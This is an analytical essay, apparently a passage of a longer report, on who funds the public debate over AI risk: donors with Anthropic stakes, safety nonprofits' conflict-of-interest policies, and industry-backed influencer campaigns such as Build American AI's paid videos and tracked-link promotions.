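The charge has some merit. A legislator who hears the same warning from a fellow, a reporter and an analyst may treat it as three independent confirmations. If one funder chose all three partly because they took the danger seriously, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The same caution applies to economists at three think tanks that share an industrial donor. But a common funder does not make people say what they otherwise wouldn't, and anyone can check the warning against sources the funder did not choose.

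Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told *Fortune* that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field at the time included hundreds of separate university labs, nonprofits and blogs. She agrees there are many groups but calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots.

The groups' public messages conflict, which supports Adelstein. ControlAI speaks bluntly about extinction, while the Seismic Foundation advises campaigners not to. A central office running a propaganda campaign would probably have settled that disagreement. The groups do share donors, staff and events, and sometimes plan projects together, as ControlAI did when it became a partner of the Frame Fellowship. Political movements ordinarily coordinate this way, so the term "industrial complex" is an exaggeration.

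### When and why Americans came to distrust AI

To support his causal claim, Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39% of Americans. The gap is real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of donors' money, because China differs from the United States in its press, its government, its recent economic growth and much else.

Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reports the same percentages, taken from an Ipsos survey, and that survey's results for other countries make Sacks's explanation look weaker. Canada was at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%, although the best-known campaigns have mostly addressed Americans and Britons. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, a period in which, by his account, propaganda should have lowered it.

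Timing is another difficulty for the charge of manufactured fear. In Pew Research Center surveys, 37% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 38% did in December 2022. The share jumped to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. The jump followed ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022, during the months when millions of people first used a capable chatbot and read about what it might do to schools and jobs.

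AI safety groups may have contributed to that rise. The Future of Life Institute's open letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement appeared in the first half of 2023 and got wide coverage, but they cost very little. The expensive projects (ControlAI's sponsorships, the accelerator and most of the grants to Tarbell) came after Pew's figure had stopped rising.

People's reasons for worrying about AI also fit badly with Sacks's account. Adelstein pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about extinction, the danger that preoccupies the billionaires. The Seismic Foundation's polling supports his claim.

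Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a directory entry for Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, lists a 2026 issue titled "Study: The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings". The issue's introduction says that years of extinction messages failed to resonate with the public. Weiss-Blatt can consistently believe that a wealthy movement tried to frighten people and failed, but Sacks's argument depends on the movement having succeeded.

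Adelstein's reply is less complete now than when he made it, because the Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertisements were about children, work and friendship. A voter who now worries about those things might have got the idea from a group that fears extinction. Pollsters who ask people only what they fear will miss this influence. But the advertisements cannot explain the distrust Sacks described, because they started three months after he wrote.

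The sharpest recent change followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers routinely put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or higher. The polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI's importance to the public grew more in a week than it had in the previous year. This measures attention rather than distrust, but a message researchers had repeated for years had suddenly reached a mass audience. Garfinkle's *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* (2026) attributes the change to people finally being scared enough to believe the warning.

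In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argues that Jacob Coxon's resignation was less spontaneous than it looked. He says Coxon had feared advanced AI long before joining OpenAI or Anthropic, and timed his departure with the help of an organised network that knows how to use the media. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems sincere and that he left two months before his shares vested, which makes profit an unlikely motive.

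If Goertzel is right, his account supports a weaker version of the charge. For years, donors paid for the research, training and events that connected people who worry about extinction, and that network may have helped one resignation reach more people than any advertisement did. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist who attended an effective altruism conference in October, told AFP that nobody would take AI safety very seriously today without the movement's pioneers. Sacks could quote him in support of the charge, but Brandes thinks the pioneers were right, and he was talking about concern over catastrophe, which is only part of Americans' distrust of AI.

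Sacks's conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Health charities spent heavily to teach people that smoking causes cancer, and the resulting fear was real and justified. To show that fear of AI is manufactured in the damaging sense, a critic must establish that the campaigners deceived people or that the danger is much smaller than they claim. A list of grants cannot establish either. Adelstein similarly said that wealthy people's agreement about a risk "isn't an argument against it".

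### The charge after Coxon's resignation

The accusation intensified within days of Coxon's post. President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax and compared them to "Russiagate", and a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his White House post but still advised Trump, repeated his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" and said tougher rules could weaken the United States against its competitors. *This Week in Startups* had already used the phrase in the title of a TWiST Ticker newsletter item, *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, about *The Washington Post*'s report on creators.

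Later critics extended the charge to AI companies. *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), published by the Chinese site Phoenix, summarises a long essay by the American blogger Kevin Bass, who published his evidence alongside it. Bass argues that the circle around Anthropic helps create alarm about AI, then receives the budgets, powers and refereeing roles that result. The essay had nearly six million views within about a day, helped by Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who has long mocked predictions of doom.

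Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which AI companies commission evaluations, safety groups publicise alarming results, donors subsidise the journalists who report them, and the resulting fear strengthens demands for more evaluators. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* focuses on Moskovitz, whose money supports think tanks that draft regulations, groups that lobby for them and, through Tarbell, some reporters who cover the subject.

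Even if every connection in the loop is real, the loop may not have produced the fear. A group that tests AI systems benefits from concern about them, as a fire inspector benefits from concern about fires, so outsiders have good reason to check its results. The Foundation for Freedom Online also relies heavily on association. It devotes several paragraphs to an adviser to an OpenAI programme who proposed restrictions on Trump's Facebook account in 2021, a proposal that has no bearing on whether any test of an AI model was accurate.

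Critics on the left start from the companies instead of the donors. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons while technology executives get rich. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares the industry's leaders to those of the tobacco companies, but considers it more likely that executives noticed the story worked and pushed it than that they made a secret agreement.

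These accounts conflict with Sacks's on the central point, whether fear of extinction protects the industry or, as he thinks, threatens it. Both effects are possible, since a strict law could hurt every company, while talk of distant dangers could delay a law on present dangers. But a critic who blames the same campaign for both crippling and enriching AI companies needs to specify which companies and laws.

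Josh Marshall asks the question more openly in *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, published on 6 October 2026 by Talking Points Memo, which he founded. He finds it bizarre that an industry describes its product as essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate everyone within a few years. He also observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) are everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it. He calls these three groups the "REL nexus".

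Marshall's observation is accurate, and it weakens the idea of an outside campaign against the industry. It can also be explained without a plot. People who believed early on that AI would transform the world had reason both to warn others and to build it first, and many of them knew each other. Some donors also invested in the companies, which raises a separate question about their motives.

### The replies

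Coefficient Giving has mostly answered by describing its views. A spokesperson told *Fortune* in November 2025 that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks", and said leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. Naina Bajekal gave Semafor almost the same statement a month later. Tani adds that critical press coverage had bothered the philanthropy, which had recently hired more staff with experience in political communication and changed its name. The statement is a fair answer to the charge of fanaticism, but it does not address the worry that one donor has too much influence over a public debate. Coefficient Giving could address that worry by publishing how much of its AI money goes to communication.

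Others object to the picture of a single movement. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat involved in effective altruism since 2017, writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. If so, money from effective altruists does not necessarily fund the extinction message, and Weiss-Blatt's total cannot fully support her title.

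Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, makes a similar accusation against the critics. He collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted the ones from dozens of hostile accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Posts using each line of attack spiked right after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups.

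Johnston sympathises with the safety groups, but he concedes that they are well funded and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. His method has the same weakness as the maps he is answering. He searched for accounts that promoted the attack, so he cannot say what share of all criticism they produced. Nor does a tie to the industry show that anyone gave an order. Many people will also react at once to a surprising event that dominates the news, without any coordination. He acknowledges that some of the heaviest posters had no known connection to the industry.

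The administration's attacks have not obviously worked. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. Her evidence is a single *Politico* poll, which cannot establish a trend, but it gives no sign that the attacks made the fear go away.

### Who pays Weiss-Blatt

It is fair to ask who funds Weiss-Blatt, since she traces other people's funding. In *About me*, she names no funder for *AI Panic*, the newsletter she started in September 2023. The only grants she lists are scholarships from her years as a student in Israel, the latest in 2015. According to Reletter, the newsletter publishes only free issues, so subscriptions do not appear to pay for it. She has held a research fellowship at the University of Southern California, written a book on how technology companies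 handle crises, and worked in public relations from 2005 to 2009 for clients in telecommunications, medical technology and other fields.

None of this shows that an AI company pays her, and her public relations work before 2010 is no reason to think so. Her independence is unconfirmed. She could settle the matter by stating who, if anyone, supports the newsletter, which would be consistent with what she asks of the groups on her map.

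Her opinions are easier to establish than her income. In an April 2026 article listed in *nirit.weiss-blatt's Techdirt Profile*, she attacked the documentary *The AI Doc* for treating claims she considers baseless as one side of a balanced debate, and described Eliezer Yudkowsky as the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. Such firm views may make her more likely to count a doubtful grant as part of the "existential risk ecosystem", but also more willing than a neutral researcher to spend years reading tax returns. Readers can judge the map's accuracy better by checking her entries against the donors' own records than by looking into her funding.

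## Donors with stakes in AI companies: Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and Anthropic

Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn fund many of the warnings about AI, and both invested early in Anthropic, which develops AI. The company went public in November 2026 and was soon worth about $1.1 trillion. Some critics think Anthropic's investors fund alarm about AI because it leads to rules that hurt the company's rivals. Others think the investors, and the groups that depend on them, are lenient toward AI companies to protect their own money.

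### The shares, the grant and the marriage

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others, according to Forbes Kazakhstan's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, and put more than $100 million into over 100 startups. In a 2023 interview for Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he said he had wanted "to displace money that doesn't care", hoping that worried investors could steer AI companies towards safety. He said the plan had failed, and complained of a gap between private concern about AI and public reluctance to act on it.

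Tallinn still owned Anthropic shares in September 2026, when the Estonian newspaper Äripäev put his fortune at €10.3 billion. Деловые ведомости's *WSJ о Яне Таллинне* (2026) reports that this was a record for Äripäev's list of the richest Estonians, and the first time the newspaper had counted those shares. The shares probably make up most of the total.

Moskovitz's holding is less certain. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* estimates that he invested $20 million to $50 million and owns between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic. At a valuation of $1.1 trillion, that stake would be worth $9 billion to $28 billion, or less if later share sales have diluted it. The wiki is not a reliable source for such figures. It gives Anthropic's value in March 2026 as $595 billion, but a funding round weeks earlier had valued the company at $380 billion.

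The wiki also reports that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved $500 million of the shares, only a portion of the stake, into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. They could no longer profit personally from those shares. Anthropic's stock market filing probably won't show how much the couple kept, because a company going public must name holders of more than 5% of its voting shares, and Moskovitz and Tallinn both seem to own much less. When The Philadelphia Inquirer reported on the two investments in April 2026, Coefficient Giving declined to comment and Tallinn did not respond.

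Coefficient Giving also has older ties to both leading AI companies. In 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Because the grant was a donation, it gave the philanthropy no share of OpenAI's later profits. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 until 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

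Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. He now works at Anthropic too, and led development of the safety policy it announced in February 2026. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports these ties.

### How $370 billion became $40 billion a year

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. He gave the figure in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, and Stan reported it for the news site The Next Web in September 2026. Berger was using an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who expected the two listings to create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year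 would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. He compared it to four or five Gates Foundations but noted that it was less than a tenth of all American giving.

The estimate assumes that donors spend 10% a year. If they spent 5%, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations, the total would be $18.5 billion a year. The estimate also covers every cause, and many of these donors may prefer to fund others, such as malaria prevention. Still, if donors spent only 0.1% of the $37 billion on public communication about AI, that would be $37 million a year, nearly as much as the $42.6 million that the best-documented projects account for in total.

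Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing to regulators in June 2026. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading the next day. The IPO was the largest ever by money raised. It brought in $81.3 billion, which rose to about $93.5 billion after the underwriters bought more shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*.

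Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion at Anthropic's early 2026 valuation of $380 billion. By October they were worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the price on 20 November, they were worth about $114 billion.

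Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so together they have nearly $2 billion in cash, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give away in 2026. Anthropic itself has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

The employees' shares and options are worth more than the founders' holdings. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) puts the employees' stake at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offering price. Staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day (Dina, 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), so most of any giving will come later.

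Stan is mainly concerned that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face breach for OpenAI, is a possible example. It relies on Coefficient Giving, whose money came mainly from Facebook, but Redwood's next grant might be funded by Anthropic shares.

This dependence could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on their first day and fell to $85 the following afternoon. The drop cut the value of the founders' pledges by about $16 billion, equal to eight years of Coefficient Giving's spending at its current rate. A nonprofit that expected some of this money would have had a reason to want the price to recover, and therefore a reason not to publish alarming findings about Anthropic.

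AI safety nonprofits lost grants promised by Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund when his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biological threats and has donated to the Tarbell Center, told *Transformer* that, unlike some FTX grants, gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would not be clawed back by courts. He is probably right, but a fall in the share price could still shrink the gifts before donors make them.

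### What each account of the bias predicts

The two accusations lead to different predictions about what Anthropic's investors will fund.

| Message | If investors want warnings to help Anthropic | If investors want to protect AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Public alarm about extinction | Plenty of money | Little money |
| Rules that Anthropic could easily meet | Plenty of money | Some money, preferably for voluntary measures |
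| A halt to AI development | Little money | Little money |
| Criticism of Anthropic | Little money | Little money |

Both accounts predict that investors will avoid funding criticism of Anthropic or campaigns for a halt, so an investor who funds either is evidence against both accounts. Only the first account gives investors a reason to fund public alarm, so whether they fund it is the best way to tell the accounts apart.

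Daniel Kokotajlo rejects the first account but worries about the second. He warned that many safety advocates may be "too cozy" with AI companies. He knows both the companies and their critics well, but he was describing a risk and did not name any group that had become too cozy.

### The case that warnings help Anthropic

The dates are evidence against the first account. Moskovitz's philanthropy funded AI safety before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In 2011, ten years before Anthropic was founded, Tallinn put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. They cannot have adopted these fears to raise the value of shares they did not yet own, though the shares may affect which remedies they prefer.

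Anthropic's own political spending fits the account better. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety regulation. *Transformer* also found that Anthropic employees had donated $401,250 to the campaigns of four such candidates. A company may sincerely want rules that also suit it, and critics are right to examine the details of any law it supports. But the $20 million came from Anthropic itself, and it paid for election work rather than videos or fellowships about extinction.

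Tallinn's public position is the strongest evidence against the first account. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected extinction within a few years if people lost control of AI. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called for a moratorium on training more capable models. He also approved of the Trump administration's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models. A shareholder trying to raise Anthropic's share price would be unlikely to support that decision publicly.

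A moratorium would probably cost Tallinn a great deal of money, because investors who value Anthropic at $1.1 trillion presumably expect it to build much better products. However, Tallinn would let companies keep selling their current models, which might protect Anthropic's lead over its rivals.

### The case that donors go easy on the companies

The first piece of evidence for the second account is a complaint from PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt. Its director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal fits the prediction, but Coefficient Giving may instead think that protests don't work, or that this group runs them badly. Funders turn down most applicants, and a rejected applicant rarely knows the real reason.

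Other groups that want to halt or slow AI development have raised money, but less of it came from Anthropic's investors than it might seem. Tallinn has donated to the Future of Life Institute, but Vitalik Buterin supplied most of its money. Open Philanthropy has funded the Center for AI Safety, but there is no evidence that its grants paid for the Team Human petition. ControlAI's main donors are unknown.

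Tallinn therefore looks like an exception to the second account, because he has given money to an organisation that wants to stop his own company's central project. The evidence on Moskovitz is weaker. Coefficient Giving's grants have mostly gone to research, policy and training, as the second account predicts, but the same pattern would appear if its staff believed that research does more good than campaigning.

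Some grantees have criticised their donors and companies in which those donors hold stakes. Tarbell's fellows have written critical stories about Anthropic while Coefficient Giving supplied most of Tarbell's grant money. *Transformer* printed Elmore's accusation against its main funder, alongside a warning that money from Anthropic's staff could lead to "group think". These examples can't show how many other grantees decided to keep quiet.

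Donors may exert this influence less by pressuring grantees than by choosing which groups to fund. In early 2026, Karnofsky argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. If donors from Anthropic agree with him, they will support evaluators and technical researchers over groups that want the company to stop. *Transformer* expects little money from sales of Anthropic shares to reach PauseAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or industry-friendly groups that oppose regulation.

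Anthropic's new safety policy makes this problem more serious. It recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky pointed out that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits likely to do these reviews. A reviewer could own no Anthropic shares but depend on donations from people who do. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford University, told *Transformer* that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, though he largely trusts Anthropic's staff to keep their pledges.

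The second account is more plausible than the first, but it is mostly a forecast, because the new money has barely begun to arrive. In a few years, anyone could test it by comparing budget growth at groups that want binding limits on AI companies with growth at groups that evaluate models for those companies. If both grew at similar rates, the fear of capture would look exaggerated.

### Remedies and who has adopted them

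Recusal, in which a person with a conflict of interest steps aside from a decision, suits grant officers and directors, including Tallinn at the Future of Life Institute, whose conflict policy covers him. It is much less useful for a main donor such as Moskovitz, because the money being granted is his own. A panel of outside advisers, like the one that assesses applications to Tallinn's fund, puts some distance between the donor and each grant.

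Selling the shares would remove the financial tie, but a donor who expected the price to rise would have less to give away. Donating the shares would transfer the tie to the charity, which would then profit from a higher price instead of the donor. The charity could fix this by selling the shares promptly and publishing the date of the sale.

A complete ban on owning Anthropic shares is also becoming impractical. The company is due to join the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December 2026. Any nonprofit with savings in a fund that tracks the index will then own a small part of Anthropic. A sensible policy would have to set a limit and distinguish a small holding through an index fund from a stake worth billions.

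Published policies vary widely. *Transformer* asked or checked several organisations about donations from AI companies and the people who work there.

| Organisation | Policy |
|---|---|
| METR, which evaluates AI models | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses corporate money from developers of the most advanced AI, and currently refuses their employees' personal donations |
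| Epoch AI | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No published conflict policy on donations from these companies' employees |

METR told *Transformer* that it had been stricter than its policy and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. As a result, it may end up with less money than evaluators that accept such donations.

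These policies focus on companies and their staff, but the largest existing donors are investors. Tarbell's rule bars donations from an Anthropic engineer with a few hundred thousand dollars in shares but allows them from Moskovitz and Tallinn. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn have together supplied 97% of Tarbell's recorded grants. Unlike the outside investors, the engineer works for a company that Tarbell's reporters cover, which is a reason to treat them differently. But the investors' financial interest is far larger, and a good policy would address it.

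Coefficient Giving wants to attract more donors. In an October 2025 post, "AI safety and security need more funders", it admitted that it controlled a large share of the field's money and asked others to "correct our blind spots". When it changed its name the following month, it reported directing more than $100 million in 2024 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and already more than twice that in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Much of this money goes to global health, so it may have done little to reduce Coefficient Giving's dependence on the couple for AI grants.

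New donors would also do less to solve the problem if many of them worked at Anthropic. They might disagree with Moskovitz about animal welfare or biology, but they would own shares in the same company. If they gave through Coefficient Giving, which seeks donors of more than $250,000 a year on its website, the same staff would recommend their grants.

Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. It shares several interests with the OpenAI Foundation, which hired one of his colleagues. But his claim about personal stakes is hard to accept while Coefficient Giving's main donor is an Anthropic investor. The organisation could address this doubt by publishing what Moskovitz and Tuna still own, what they have given away, and how it handles grants that affect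 Anthropic.

### Omidyar Network and *The Guardian*

The problem also arises with donors outside the AI safety community. Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, disclosed in April 2024 that it had bought nearly 50,000 shares in Anthropic. In February 2026 *The Guardian* launched "Reworked", a series on how AI is changing work, in partnership with Omidyar Network. The newspaper did not initially tell readers about the investment.

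The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, made the complaint in *The Guardian's funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest*. The article misdates Omidyar Network's founding by 20 years and quotes only critics from conservative watchdog groups. Its main facts are still credible because Omidyar Network announced the purchase itself and *The Guardian* later added a note about it, though without giving the size of the investment.

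A spokesperson for *The Guardian* described the series as "fully and completely editorially independent from its funding sources". Omidyar Network referred to its guidance on funding journalism and to the newspaper's description of the series. The critics gave no example of the donor controlling an article, but the newspaper, like NBC News, did not explain the late disclosure in its reply.

It is not obvious what Omidyar Network had to gain from a series about AI and jobs, which could make readers angry at AI companies or persuade them that the technology is powerful enough to be worth buying. The conflict of interest was more direct when Jasmine Sun, who had also received Omidyar money, wrote about Anthropic's employees.

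*The Guardian* has also hosted Tarbell fellows, so Anthropic investors have helped pay for its AI coverage through two organisations. The newspaper could disclose this by naming the investors, and the size of their stakes where known, in any article they helped fund that mentions Anthropic or a competitor.

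## Paid influencers on the other side: Build American AI

Investors and executives who expect to profit from AI also pay for messages about it. Build American AI, a nonprofit that favours the AI industry, has offered influencers up to $5,000 a video to warn about China's progress. Other campaigns, whose backers are harder to identify, defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China and attacked "AI doomers". The five questions about payment, amount, control, disclosure and interest apply to all these campaigns too.

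### The super PAC and its sister nonprofit

Build American AI is the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Unlike a super PAC, Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, because it is a 501(c)(4) group. It argues for the kind of federal rules that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz prefer, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

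Silicon Valley executives and investors launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. A later newsletter article, *The Influence Machine*, reported that it had $140 million, most of it unspent. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a wider total of more than $180 million for industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among the donors. These donors support different sides, since Anthropic's $20 million went to Public First Action, which backs the safety camp's candidates.

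Much of the election money buys ordinary advertising. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Neither phrase concerns AI. Google's public archive shows that a group called Think Big placed the Utah advertisement, but there is no such archive for payments to influencers.

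### The $5,000 offer

In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began pitching Build American AI's campaign to lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram. Taylor Lorenz revealed the offers in *WIRED*. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, recounts her finding that an SM4 employee said the aim was to subtly shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans' safety and well-being. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the agency encouraged influencers to discuss jobs, data privacy and national security.

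According to *The Influence Machine*, Build American AI's brief included sample scripts warning that China was taking Americans' jobs. One script ended with "I'm Team USA!!!" SM4 wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, particularly those making "left-leaning female lifestyle and family" content. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied.

A sample script gives a creator more freedom than the fixed one that Sabine Hossenfelder said she turned down, but much less than a grant from the Future of Life Institute does. The choice of messenger is more troubling than the script. If a mother who usually posts about family life gave her opinion of Chinese AI, her followers would have little reason to suspect that a group with ties to OpenAI's president had suggested it. That fits the definition of astroturfing unless she discloses this in the video. A label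 reading "ad" would not identify Build American AI.

The warning about China's progress may be sound. Many people with no stake in an American AI company share it, just as many people worry about extinction without being paid to. The reports describe what SM4 offered influencers, which is weaker evidence about how many accepted or how they labelled their videos.

### Tracked links and Urban Legend

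On 16 November 2026, Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, which concludes that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" been paid to promote a series of articles over more than a year. Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI, each promoting a single link. Many attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", or defended the Trump administration's policy on China and chips, including Nvidia's sales to China. Only three of the promoted articles were cautious about AI.

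Dowdell did not have contracts or bank records. He inferred the payments from the links in the posts:

1. Many of the shortened links passed through an address called mycreator.studio before they reached the article. The address carried a code for the creator and the campaign.
2. Several clues tie that address to Urban Legend, an influencer marketing firm. Links from another address that *WIRED* had identified as Urban Legend's were passing through mycreator.studio as early as 2021. Many of the pages at the end of the chain also recorded "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.
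3. Urban Legend pays for results. Terms in a 2023 copy of its software promise creators "fees for Conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than 100 of its tracked links also posted an invitation to become "a paid influencer", with a referral link to the firm.

The first two steps are strong. The third is fairly strong, although the terms are older than the posts, and a creator whose link nobody clicked might have earned nothing. It is much harder to tell who hired Urban Legend, because the codes do not identify the client. The firm has a wide range of clients, some with opposing aims, and most of its campaigns have nothing to do with AI. It declined to comment. The links therefore do not prove that Nvidia paid for the posts about its chips.

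Some of the articles also look like paid work. The website Trending Politics filed four of its five articles in these campaigns as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, published an unsigned article praising the chip sales, and Urban Legend created its first link to the article within two and a half hours. A reader could therefore follow an unlabelled post to an unlabelled advertisement and mistake both for independent opinions.

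Most of the posts did not mention payment. One was labeled an ad and named Build American AI, which is better disclosure than many creators give. That label is also the best evidence that the group was behind at least one of the campaigns. If so, Urban Legend was distributing Build American AI's message alongside articles that welcomed the sale of advanced chips to China, which Build American AI's scripts present as a threat. This makes a single industry plan unlikely.

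News coverage stated the finding with more certainty. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, omits "likely", though the summary includes "reportedly". The article also says the influencers reached 14 million followers. That is the possible audience, and DiResta explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* why the real one may be far smaller. Six foreign networks that targeted the 2022 American midterms produced 705,864 tweets, of which 84% got no likes. Her warning that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact applies equally to Team Human's 300 million subscribers.

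### Two earlier campaigns and a lawmaker's reply

Model Republic had found similar signs in January 2026, in attacks on a bill in Congress that would have created a review of advanced chip exports to America's adversaries. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* reports that influencers began attacking the bill the day after President Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. More than a dozen conservative accounts posted almost identical attacks within 27 hours, and two made the same typing error. In *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*, Johnston suspects a different firm, Influenceable, and reports that a similar wave of attacks targeted a Florida bill on data centres in February.

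The shared error is good evidence of a shared text, but people can copy a text without being paid. The tracked links are better evidence of payment because a marketing firm has a commercial reason to count clicks.

The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes a message on X in which the bill's sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "You and your paid minions are fighting to sell millions of advanced AI chips". Nobody had shown that Nvidia paid the people he was referring to.

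The Federal Election Commission had no quorum at the time. The Federal Trade Commission's guides apply more readily to posts that praise Nvidia than to videos about extinction, but the agency would still need to establish who paid.

NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026) reports that 35% of TikTok influencers in an undercover test before the midterms agreed to promote candidates without disclosing the payment. The test did not involve AI, but an agency working for either side of the AI dispute would recruit in the same market.

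### Innovation Council Action and the attacks on safety advocates

In September 2026, Johnston analyzed the attacks that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. He named Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, another political group, among those that did most to spread the attacks. One argument he tracked was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. A few of the critics without known industry ties were on the left, and they dismiss fears about AI as industry hype.

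Innovation Council Action exists to support the Trump administration's approach to AI, and Model Republic links it to David Sacks. Like Build American AI, it is a 501(c)(4) group. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains that the group does not have to reveal how much it has raised until it files its annual tax return. Transformer found no record of the group spending directly on federal elections or giving to federal political committees.

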